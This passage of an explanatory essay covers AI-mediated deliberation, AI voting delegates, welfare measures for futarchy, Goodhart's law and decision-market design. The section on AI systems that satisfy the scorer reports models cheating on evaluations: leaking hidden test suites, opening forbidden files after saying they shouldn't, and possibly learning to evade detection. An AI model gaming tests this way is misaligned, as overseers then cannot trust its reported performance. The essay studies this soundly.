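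The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. In an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority's position more often than away from it.

No independent team appears to have replicated these results, and the researchers tested the machine only on groups of up to five. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to please a thousand people could be short and bland. They suggest dividing the thousand among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two more stages. People could check the statement at every stage, but any bias for or against the minority could also compound. They also warn that the prediction model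 may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, which would give them less say in the simulated election.

Critics have questioned the value of an endorsed statement. An article in Communications of the ACM objects that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect one another, so the machine may only have found wording they would endorse. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and thought the machine was more objective than it was. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus.

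A more practical difficulty for someone writing a welfare measure is that agreement on a broad statement doesn't show how people would trade one goal against another. Five people may endorse the statement that Britain should protect both jobs and the climate, but the legislature still won't know how many jobs they would give up for a given cut in carbon emissions.

### Dividing a short list fairly

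Another approach replaces the search for agreement with a short list of statements that represents the population proportionally, including views that contradict each other. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this with a mathematical guarantee.

If a list of five statements represents 100 people, each statement stands for 20 of them, so any 20 people who share a view have a claim to one. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, requires that everyone can be assigned to a statement, 20 people to each, so that the list ignores no group of 20 or more. With a cutoff score of 4 out of 5, the list ignores a group if all its members would give some possible statement at least 4, but each gives their assigned statement less than 4. The list must ignore no such group at any other cutoff either.

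The procedure uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. In a generative query, it writes the statement that a group of people would like best, judged by the rating of, for example, the 20th most satisfied person in the group. The procedure starts with a generative query for all 100 people. It then uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who would rate the resulting statement highest, assigns the statement to them, and removes them from the pool. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people and so on until it has five statements.

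This works if the answers are perfect. Suppose that 20 people would all give some statement at least 4. All 20 are still in the pool at the start of the round in which the first of them leaves, so the model could write their statement in that round. Whatever it writes must therefore get at least 4 from 20 people, and everyone who leaves in that round gives it at least 4. So at least one of the original 20 is assigned a statement they rate at least 4, and the list has not ignored the group. This holds for every statement that anyone could write, including ones that no participant thought of.

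In the pilot, 100 US residents gave their opinions on abortion policy, and the program reduced these to five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. In this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive on a subject as divisive as abortion, especially since the statements were drawn from other people's opinions.

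The original guarantee fails when the model makes mistakes, as real models do. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved a version that weakens gradually as the errors grow. A group must then be somewhat larger, or somewhat more dissatisfied, for the guarantee to cover it. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the balanced rule gives the larger group nine-tenths of the words. In tests on drug reviews and on a discussion from Polis, an online platform for public debate, their program did better than four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

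The guarantee only covers groups that are large enough. With five statements, a view held by 19% of people could be left out. A longer list would cover smaller groups, but fewer people would read it. The statements may also contradict each other, so someone still has to choose between them. The list gives a legislature a good picture of how people's views divide, but it doesn't solve the aggregation problem that Ana, Ben and Chloe had.

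### Delegates that vote for you

Both methods require people to write down their opinions, and the Habermas Machine also requires them to return and vote. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a live platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, argues that AI mediation reduces the mediator's work but not the participants'. An AI delegate could reduce the participants' work too, by voting or negotiating for a citizen based on what it has learned about her views.

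In 2018 César Hidalgo, who studies collective behaviour and technology, proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen trains a software agent to read every policy proposal and indicate her preference on it. Elections force people to choose between bundles of policies, so a voter who likes one party's tax plans and another's energy plans has to give up one of them. Voting directly on each proposal would solve this, but hardly anybody has time to read them all.

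Recent figures suggest the agent would usually predict a citizen's vote in a presidential election correctly. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, profiles of 5,141 Americans who had reported their 2020 vote in a survey. The profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Each model correctly named the person's candidate about 85% of the time. But this is a fairly easy test, since anyone told that a voter is very conservative could make a good guess.

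Preferences between policies are harder to predict. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A better baseline is the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. For left-wing volunteers choosing Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models were also right between 65% and 77% of the time on pairs from the same candidate's programme, where the bundle rule doesn't apply.

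These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better. They also had only each person's demographic profile and stated political leaning to work from, and none of the person's own choices. That is closer to guessing what a typical 26-year-old liberal graduate in Rio wants than to representing a particular person. More personal information does seem to help. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites earlier research in which such information made predictions of individual survey answers more accurate and less biased. But *Habermolt* found that longer profiles barely made its representatives' opinions more distinctive.

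A delegate's politics are also hard to check in advance. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine language models the official booklets for 48 Swiss federal votes and asked them to vote. A model's answers to a standard political questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned in the referenda, although nine models are too few to rule out a weak link. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked a model to recommend parties to German voters. For just under 70% of them, it recommended the same party as a formula that compares voters' positions with experts' ratings of the parties. The model was much more likely than the formula to recommend the far-right AfD, and it rarely recommended Die Linke or the BSW. The formula isn't necessarily right about which party is best for a voter, but a delegate should not have a political lean of its own.

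### How errors change the result

Suppose 52% of citizens favour a proposal, 48% oppose it, and each citizen's delegate has a 75% chance of voting as she would. On average, three-quarters of the supporters' delegates vote yes, adding 39 points, and a quarter of the opponents' delegates also vote yes, adding another 12. The expected result is 51–49. When delegates are equally accurate for both sides, their errors halve the majority's lead but don't reverse it on average. If the errors were independent, chance would still reverse the result about 22% of the time in a town of 1,000 voters, but almost never in a country of millions.

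Unequal accuracy is more dangerous. In the Brazilian study, every model predicted the choices of college-educated volunteers better than those of other volunteers. Suppose half of the citizens are graduates, most graduates oppose the proposal, and graduates' delegates predict their choices correctly more often than other citizens' delegates do.

| Group | Citizens | In favour | Delegates' accuracy | Expected delegate votes in favour |
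|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50 | 12 | 85% | 15.9 |
| Non-graduates | 50 | 40 | 65% | 29.5 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 75% | 45.4 |

Average accuracy is still 75%, but the proposal now loses by about 45 to 55. Non-graduates support it strongly enough that it would pass if the delegates voted accurately. But on average, their delegates cast 14 of their 40 yes votes as no, and only 3.5 of their no votes as yes. A larger electorate would make the wrong result more certain.

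Qi and colleagues found errors of roughly this size despite 85% accuracy. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share in 2020 was only 3.1 points off, but it was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by more than 13 points, although the survey included only 89 of them. Across the three elections in the study, Claude's estimated gap between men and women was about three times the actual gap.

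Asking the model again does not help, because it repeats its mistakes. Claude gave the same answer five times out of five for more than 99% of voters. Telling Claude to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its worst racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, but leaving out race raised the average error between racial groups by about 40% for both. Telling a delegate less about a person can therefore reduce or increase these errors. Condorcet's hopeful result about large electorates assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but millions of delegates running on one model would not.

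An auditor who knew each group's accuracy could correct the totals. In the table, 59% of the non-graduates' delegates vote yes. If delegates err at the same rate in both directions, a group with no supporters would show 35% yes votes and a group made up entirely of supporters would show 65%, so 59% implies true support of 80%, or 40 people out of 50. To find the accuracies, though, the auditor would have to ask a sample of real people in each group, and the delegates would then be part of a survey.

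Language models may be better suited to estimating public opinion than to voting on citizens' behalf. The preferences of a random 5% of the Brazilian volunteers explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the 67 proposals were with the full group. When Gudiño-Rosero added predictions for some of the remaining volunteers, this rose to about 75%. The gain was smaller with larger samples, falling to around 7 to 10 percentage points for a sample of 25%. An official with little money for polling could use such estimates without treating them as votes.

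### When the prediction is right

Even perfectly accurate delegates would have a problem, because people's opinions can change when they discuss a question. In a DeepMind experiment, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who used the Habermas Machine to discuss nine questions over three weeks. The share of participants who thought the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. Perfect delegates trained on the participants' earlier opinions would have rejected the proposal, while delegates trained on their later opinions would have passed it. The later opinion isn't necessarily better, particularly as the assembly heard no expert testimony, but participants formed it by considering the question, and nobody could have inferred it from their earlier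 views.

The voter also has to authorise the vote. A husband who knows exactly how his wife would vote still can't fill in her ballot. In the Habermas Machine, predictions only decide which drafts participants see, and the participants then rank those drafts themselves. An AI delegate's prediction, by contrast, becomes the vote, even if its owner has never heard of the bill. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI to help people reflect, exchange views and combine them, without making judgements on their behalf. A delegate could follow that advice by explaining each bill and waiting for its owner to confirm the vote, but the owner would then have to do much of the reading the delegate was supposed to save her.

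## Writing the goal as a measure that can be scored

A betting market can't pay out on a goal like "a fairer and healthier country". Traders need a number, as does an AI system comparing policies. Traders also need to know when the number will be published and to trust whoever computes it.

Hanson's suggestion for central banks shows how specific the measure has to be. The government would publish a formula that takes, for each of the next forty quarters, the growth rate minus unemployment, minus inflation, minus a penalty for how much each of the three had changed. Ten years later, anyone with the official statistics could work out what a contract was worth. For national policy, a contract would pay GDP+ units of an asset that keeps earning a return, such as index fund shares. If GDP+ were 0.127, the holder would get 0.127 shares.

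### Components, weights and dates

Hanson's simplest version of GDP+ is a discounted average of the square root of each year's GDP, so doubling GDP raises the score by only 41%. Another of his versions takes a square root for each social group, so one more unit of output raises the score about twice as much if it goes to a group that has 25 units as it would for a group that has 100.

Hanson's possible additions include lifespan and even "cultural prowess", and economists have been building broader measures for decades. The Carnegie Council describes the Genuine Progress Indicator, which grew out of an index that Herman Daly and John Cobb developed in 1989. It starts from personal consumption and adjusts it. *Beyond GDP*, a Hoover Institution paper, faults a 2009 commission on measuring social progress for criticising GDP without offering a clear alternative. It asks Americans what dollar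 value they place on giving up various tangible and intangible things. This puts everything in one unit, but people often pay a great deal for things that don't make them better off, and the rich can name higher prices than the poor.

The formula must also specify who counts, and how much. Hanson suggests, as an example, a weight of 10% for any person anywhere and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants. He thinks how to treat changes in population may be among the hardest choices. Under a proposal by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, each citizen would report once a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their life had gone, and the sum would be national welfare. A country of 20 million people who all report 0.5 would then score higher than one of 10 million who all report 0.8, by 10 million to 8 million. An average would avoid this problem, but it would rise if the unhappiest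 people emigrated. Citizens would also have a reason to exaggerate once their answers affected policy.

In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists Merkle's idea alongside a more radical one. The nation would make citizenships tradeable, add their market value to that of all its real estate and other priced assets, and try to raise the total, much as the owner of an apartment complex tries to raise rents. The total would be easy to compute. But the price of a citizenship depends on people close to buying or selling one, so it would be a poor measure of how life is going for someone who would never sell.

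The legislature also has to choose how far ahead the measure looks. Hanson's basic formula runs into the indefinite future and discounts it by "a few percent" a year, so the final payment never arrives. He offers two ways to settle bets sooner. The formula could add up the next twenty years and a weighted value for welfare as the government defines it at the end of that period. Or it could combine this year's score with next year's total, as defined next year. Either way, traders would be betting partly on what a future legislature will value.

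Hanson would have several independent agencies collect similar data separately and use the median as the official figure. If three agencies report 0.52, 0.53 and 0.70, the official figure is 0.53, so a single corrupt agency can't move it far. He would also bar the markets from approving any policy that substantially changes how welfare is measured, since traders would otherwise back a law whose only effect was to improve the statistics.

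Legislators may amend the formula by passing a bill, but frequent amendments create more work for the agencies. Each proposal creates contracts tied to the formula in force at the time, and these contracts stay open until the agencies have published every figure they depend on. If a legislature rewrote the formula every year for twenty years, the agencies could have to compute twenty versions of national welfare at once.

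### Two policies under one formula

Suppose the legislature settles on indexes of income, health and leisure, all on the same scale, and scores each year as

score = 0.5 × income + 0.4 × health + 0.1 × leisure.

National welfare is the discounted sum of the next twenty yearly scores. At a discount rate of r, the score in year t is multiplied by 1/(1 + r)^t.

Traders are considering two laws and agree on all the effects of both. A law allowing longer working hours would raise income by 3 points and lower leisure by 5 in each of the twenty years. This changes the yearly score by 1.5 − 0.5 = +1. A clean-air law would lower income by 2 points for the first ten years, while firms replace equipment, and raise health by 10 points for the next ten, as fewer people fall ill. This changes the yearly score by −1 in the first decade and +4 in the second.

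| Formula | Longer hours | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, 2% discount rate | +16.4 | +20.5 |
| Original weights, 5% discount rate | +12.5 | +11.2 |
| Income and health both at 0.45, 5% discount rate | +10.6 | +14.4 |
| Original weights, 2% discount rate, first ten years only | +9.0 | −9.0 |

The clean-air law wins at a discount rate of 2% and loses at 5%, and the order switches at about 4.1%. Hanson's "a few percent" could mean any of these. A legislature might leave the discount rate to its economists as a technical detail, but in this case the rate decides which law passes. At 5%, moving only 0.05 of weight from income to health makes the clean-air law win again. Better forecasting can't help here, because nobody in the example disagrees about a fact.

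### How a measure fails once it steers decisions

The last row of the table shows a failure caused by the ten-year horizon. Within that period the clean-air law has only costs, so a market or an AI system would correctly predict that it lowers measured welfare. A longer horizon would fix this example, but no horizon is long enough to capture some effects. If a policy destroys the world, nobody collects on their bets, so prices reflect only futures in which somebody survives to pay. Hanson suggests adding to the measure an official estimate of how much risk of destruction the nation has run so far. No later event could confirm that estimate, so traders would in effect be forecasting an agency's opinion.

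If the formula leaves out quiet streets, a mechanism that maximizes it can sacrifice any quiet street for a little more income. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a formal version of this argument by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which leaving out some of people's preferences can be catastrophic once a system uses resources optimally for the rest.

Hanson replies that legislators should include everything that matters, even if they can measure it only roughly. Teachers paid by test scores neglect whatever the tests miss, and paying them on very noisy measures of everything else would expose them to too much risk. But he argues that speculators are nearly indifferent to risk and do no hidden work that the measure could distort. He would have independent commissions rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world, and include the median ranking in each city's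 welfare measure. This is a good answer for speculators, but it doesn't cover the people who write and carry out the proposals, who can still shape a policy to please the commissions.

Even a measure that includes every component of the goal can stop tracking the goal when people use it to choose policies. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing four mechanisms behind it.

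The mildest form of Goodhart's law, regressional Goodhart, can arise from random measurement error alone. Suppose the true effects of proposed policies and the errors in measuring them both follow bell curves around zero, with the same spread. The top-ranked policies got there partly by luck, so one that scores +4 will deliver about +2 on average. A statistician can correct for this by halving every estimate, and the top policy remains the best choice. Traders won't make this correction, though, because the contracts pay on the measured figure, including its errors.

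Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between measure and goal holds only over the range people have seen. Income may be a fair guide to how well people live in countries with ordinary working weeks, but not in a country that has raised income by adopting an eighty-hour week. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem as harder to anticipate, because nothing looks wrong while the measure is only weakly optimized.

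In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure doesn't affect the goal. Children in homes with many books may be healthier because their parents are educated. Sending books to every family would raise an index based on books without making the children healthier. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone trying to game the measure. Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the tons of nails it produced and made a few enormous ones.

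Whether a flawed measure is just less useful or does harm depends partly on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a very weak form of the law. But if enormous errors are more common than enormous real gains, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores, a higher one tends to go with a worse result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier paper's assumption that the errors are unrelated to the goal. They found that the nature of the effect stayed the same when neither the goal nor the error was prone to extreme values. When only the error was prone to them, they found an example in which raising the measure too far makes the result worse.

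This suggests that a legislature should worry more about a component that can occasionally be wildly wrong, such as the dollar value of a forest, than about one that is always slightly off, such as hours of leisure. Capping how much any component can add to the score would limit the damage, but it would also ignore real gains above the cap.

Hanson accepts that speculators would reward policies that raise the error in the welfare measure as well as policies that raise welfare. He notes that any government that learns from crude statistics runs the same risk, and that firms usually manage it when they set incentives for salespeople and chief executives. But a firm's managers can quietly disregard a figure they no longer trust, while a government under a binding rule cannot.

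### AI systems that satisfy the scorer

Developers train AI models by rewarding high scores, so they face the legislature's problem of writing a goal as a measure, on a smaller scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates its scorer, out of its results because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this, but warned that later models might be.

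In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model sometimes cheated instead of doing the task. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of a secret test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A statistics agency could similarly produce a welfare figure that depends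 mostly on how it treats suspicious gains.

The behaviour is common in other models too. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments and planted a way to cheat in most of them. One task was to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer held the coordinates. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs and then opened the file in its next step. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and exploited fewer of those they found, so greater capability has not solved the problem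 by itself.

Some recent figures are much lower. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, according to results from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its score 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. A low rate is encouraging, but Phan and colleagues caution that it shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

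These rates give little evidence of how often an AI system would game a government's welfare formula, because national welfare has no answer key that the system could find in a nearby folder. But the tests mostly relied on common sense to rule out cheating, and a welfare formula would also rely heavily on common sense. For example, an AI system told to raise GDP might propose that neighbours pay each other to mind their children, which would raise GDP without giving the children any more care.

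### What the remedies cost

Hanson offers two ways to protect rights. The legislature could count violations in the formula and give them a large negative weight. But if each wrongful imprisonment subtracts 1,000 points, a policy that imprisons one innocent person and gains 1,001 points elsewhere still passes. Officials would also have a reason to record fewer violations. Alternatively, the constitution could let courts reject any policy that violates a stated right, whatever its score. Only this option prevents gains elsewhere from outweighing a right, but it is less clear because traders must guess how judges will rule. It also needs a threshold for risk, since almost any road-building programme will probably kill someone, and a court that blocked every policy with such a risk would block nearly everything.

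Another remedy is to use several measures and require a policy to do well on all of them. This makes gaming harder, since a trick that inflates one figure may not affect the others, but it also favours the status quo. If laws were not allowed to lower income, health or leisure, both laws in the example would fail, because one reduces leisure and the other reduces income for a decade.

A separate measure can instead serve as a check. *BAITBENCH* (2026), another test of AI agents, plants a shortcut that works on the public data but not on data held back from the agent, then compares the two scores. A government could compare the official measure with a survey whose questions were not released in advance, and investigate when only the official measure improved. The questions would have to stay secret for the survey to be useful, and citizens would have to trust whoever kept them.

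Legislators can also correct the formula after a mistake, but that is too late for irreversible decisions. Hanson's market veto, based on welfare as the legislature will define it a year later, is meant to catch such mistakes earlier. He admits that the veto might give more power to representatives with private knowledge of coming changes, but he considers this an acceptable drawback.

That leaves a veto by a person or a court, which can stop a policy for reasons that aren't in any formula. The wider the veto, the less citizens can learn from the published measure about how they are governed, and the more a lobbyist gains by persuading whoever holds the veto. A veto also works only if its holder notices the problem. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if later models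 showed much less such misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

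## Running a decision market, step by step

Suppose a country has chosen a welfare measure that runs from 0 to 1. A housing group wants a law letting owners build flats near railway stations without special permission. To get it passed, the group has to convince traders, not legislators, that the measure will end higher with the law than without it.

### From proposal to payout

Anyone who pays a fee may propose a law. Hanson suggests $100,000 as an example of a cautious rule, and the government would pay the proposer ten times that amount if the law passed. A proposer with a one-in-ten chance of success would break even on average. The proposal has to state what people must do to comply, what happens if they don't, and which existing policies it replaces. It also sets a short period in which traders can approve it. Courts can reject it if it violates a constitutional right or would substantially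 change how agencies measure welfare.

The exchange then opens two markets, "adopted" and "rejected". In both, a contract pays the measure's final value in dollars, so it pays $0.70 if the measure ends at 0.70. The exchange cancels all trades and returns the money in the "adopted" market if the law fails, and in the "rejected" market if it passes. Suppose adopted contracts trade at $0.62 and rejected ones at $0.58. Traders then seem to expect the law to raise the measure by 0.04, although part of the gap could reflect what the law's passage would reveal about the country.

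Prices fluctuate, so Hanson would adopt a law only when the markets "clearly" favour it. Under one test he offers, the gap must be at least twice the bid-ask spread in each market, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. (The spread is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell minus the highest at which anyone offers to buy.) If both spreads are one cent, the law needs a lead of 0.02. Its lead is 0.04, so it passes unless the veto market based on next year's definition of welfare clearly points the other way. Once passed, the law takes effect immediately and overrides any ordinary law that conflicts with it.

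The exchange now refunds everyone who traded in the rejected market. A trader who paid $62 for 100 adopted contracts receives $70 if the measure ends at 0.70, a gain of $8. She loses $7 if it ends at 0.55. If the law had failed, she would have got her $62 back. She can sell before the final figure is known, as soon as other traders agree with her, because once the law has passed her contracts are ordinary bets on national welfare.

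Traders aren't paid for correctly predicting the gap, because once the law has passed, nobody can check the forecast of 0.58 without it. If a recession lowers the measure to 0.50, the trader loses $12 even if the law did as much good as she expected. Someone who understands housing but has no view on the business cycle therefore has to take a large risk to profit from a small piece of knowledge.

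### Splitting a dollar

The exchange can provide these refunds without reversing any trades. For each dollar it receives, a bank issues one "adopted dollar" token, which pays $1 if the law passes, and one "rejected dollar" token, which pays $1 if it fails. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank takes no risk. Our trader hands over $62, receives 62 of each token, and swaps her adopted dollars for 100 contracts that pay the measure if the law passes. She keeps the rejected dollars, which refund her $62 if the law fails.

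| What she holds | Law passes, measure ends at 0.70 | Law passes, measure ends at 0.55 | Law fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adopted contracts | $70 | $55 | $0 |
| 62 rejected dollars | $0 | $0 | $62 |
| Total | $70 | $55 | $62 |

She has nothing at risk if the law doesn't pass. She could also use her rejected dollars to buy about 107 contracts at 0.58 in the other market, so the same $62 can fund a bet in each market.

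A trader who thinks 0.62 is too high can split an adopted dollar again, into one contract that pays the measure and another that pays 1 minus the measure. He sells the first for 0.62 and keeps the second, which has cost him 0.38. If he does this 100 times and the measure ends at 0.70, the contracts he kept pay $30. He paid $38 for them, so he loses $8, which the buyer of the other contracts gains.

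The split also shows why a law's chance of passing need not affect the price. If the chance is 70%, an adopted dollar is worth 70 cents today, and a contract expected to pay $0.62 if the law passes is worth 0.7 × $0.62, or 43.4 cents. The contract therefore costs 43.4/70, or 0.62, adopted dollars. If the chance is 10%, the two values fall to 10 cents and 6.2 cents, and the contract still costs 0.62 adopted dollars.

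The reward for research does depend on the proposal's chance of passing. If that chance is 10%, a trader who is sure the measure would end at 0.70 expects to make only 80 cents on her $62. Hanson concedes that people gain little by backing unlikely proposals, but says every known political system has a similar problem. He suggests that these people try their idea on a smaller scale first, or use the same insight to bet on laws that do pass.

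### A program that always trades

The steps so far assume that somebody is always willing to take the other side of a trade. But a law about flats near stations may attract only a handful of traders, and Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, point out that few people want to join a market where few people trade. Posting an offer there can be a mistake, because it gives away information with little chance of a profit. To solve this problem, Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced a type of automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell.

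The version most people use is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps count of the contracts of each kind that traders hold, q₁, q₂ and so on, and calculates a cost function:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of one kind of contract is the rate at which C rises as traders buy it:

p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

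The prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b makes prices move less with each trade.

In the adopted market, one contract pays the measure and the other pays 1 minus the measure. Both prices start at 0.50. If b is 100,000, a trader who wants to raise the first price to 0.62 has to buy b ln(0.62/0.38), or about 48,955 contracts, for $27,444. The next person can buy 100 contracts for $62.01 and barely move the price. If b were only 1,000, those 100 contracts would cost $63.17 and raise the price from 0.62 to 0.643, which could be enough to decide whether a law passed.

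The program is expected to lose money to informed traders, but its loss is limited. The contracts can't pay out more than the largest q, and C is always at least that large. The program has taken in C minus C's starting value, which is b ln n when there are n kinds of contract. So it can never lose more than b ln n, a limit that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) also derives. With b = 100,000 and two kinds of contract, the limit is about $69,000, however many people trade.

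The actual loss would usually be much smaller. If the price stays at 0.62 and the measure ends at 0.70, the program loses about $6,800. It would lose nearly the full $69,000 only if the measure ended close to 0 or 1 and traders had predicted it. The sponsor can also split the $69,000 into adopted and rejected dollars and fund both markets with it, since only one of them will pay out.

Chen and Pennock describe the loss as what a patron agrees to pay to gather information. The patron would be the shareholders in a company, and presumably the taxpayers in a national futarchy. Revising his earlier proposal in *Futarchy Details*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that subsidies should average roughly a third of the value proposals add. He would make them especially large just before the period in which prices count, so that people reveal what they know before it begins.

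For a national law, $69,000 would buy little protection against manipulation. If both markets stood at 0.58, anyone could pass the law by spending about $4,900 to raise the adopted price to 0.60, provided nobody traded against them. With b at 100 million, this would cost $4.9 million, but the sponsor could then lose $69 million. Chen and Pennock showed that no change of formula removes this trade-off, because for a given maximum loss, a market maker that is harder to move at some prices is easier to move at others. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) studies market makers that adjust as trading goes on, so the sponsor wouldn't have to guess the right b in advance.

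The program also undermines Hanson's test for a clear lead, which sets the threshold at twice the spread. The program buys and sells very small amounts at the same price, so the spread and the threshold are both practically zero. A government that used this market maker would need to require a fixed lead, such as 0.02, or use the statistical test that Hanson later proposed. In that test, officials fit a model that treats the observed prices as true prices plus noise, and approve the law only if they are confident enough that the gap isn't due to chance.

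The logarithmic formula suits conditional bets because a bet on one event given a second doesn't change the estimated chance of the second. Hanson (2007) proved this in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, and also proved that only logarithmic rules guarantee it when there are three or more possible events. So in a single market covering both questions, a bet on welfare if the law passes wouldn't change the estimated chance that it passes.

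A trader who treats each trade as her last does best by moving the price to her honest estimate. This incentive can fail when the price also determines which option is chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

### Hanson's answers to objections

Most laws would never come near a lead of 0.02. A new stadium has no visible effect on national welfare, and even the law on flats would have to be remarkably good to raise a national index by four points in a hundred. Hanson proposes putting general policies to the market instead. Traders might approve a rule that the country builds any stadium expected to raise a measure of regional welfare, and smaller markets would then settle each case. This is probably the only way to make futarchy work for ordinary decisions,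 but traders would then approve many of the welfare measures in daily use, and elected representatives would control only the national one.

People might also submit more proposals than traders could study, and bad ones would pass. The basic rule ignores the time and money spent studying a proposal, because they are already spent by the time of the decision, whether or not the law passes. The fee is meant to limit the number of proposals. A property developer could probably find $100,000 easily, but a tenants' group with a good idea would have to look for investors and share the reward with them.

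The fixed reward also encourages proposers to split up large reforms. The government pays $1 million whether a law raises the measure by 0.02 or by 0.20, so proposers can earn more by dividing one large reform into several that each just pass. Hanson's revised scheme mostly fixes this. He would auction regular slots for proposals, perhaps one a week or one a day, and pay successful proposers perhaps a third of the market's estimate of what their law is worth. At that rate, a reform valued at $30 million would earn its proposer $10 million, whether it passed whole or in pieces. The scheme needs an outcome measure that can be converted into money, which is easy for a firm but hard for a country.

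Hanson would let traders loosen the rules themselves. If the basic rule set a $10 million fee, traders could approve an easier track with a $10,000 fee when they expected the extra laws to raise welfare on average. But they would have to estimate the value of laws that nobody had written yet.

When several related proposals are open at once, the simplest approach is to adopt the first to reach the threshold, according to Hanson's reply to *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Traders can then decide whether to cancel it or add others. In principle, one logarithmic market could cover all 1,024 combinations of ten proposals and cost the sponsor no more than ten separate markets, but Hanson warns that updating the prices could require an impractical amount of computing.

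Traders can repeal a law by the same procedure as soon as they learn that it was a mistake, which is faster than waiting for an election. But the threshold that guards against noise also makes bad laws harder to repeal. If traders learn that the measure will probably end at 0.59 with the law and 0.60 without it, repeal leads by only 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the law stays.

A law can also fail because everyone expects it to pass eventually. Suppose it would raise the measure from 0.58 to 0.62, and traders think that if it fails today it has a 75% chance of passing next month. The rejected contract then trades at 0.61, and the lead shrinks to 0.01. Hanson's solution is to first propose that the country commit to not reconsidering the law for a long time if it fails in the next round. He expects this commitment to have a large lead, but with these numbers its lead would also be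 only 0.01. Traders expect 0.62 with the commitment, because the law then passes, and 0.61 without it. The problem may partly correct itself, since each failure should make traders less sure that the law will ever pass. Once they put the chance at 50%, the lead rises to 0.02.

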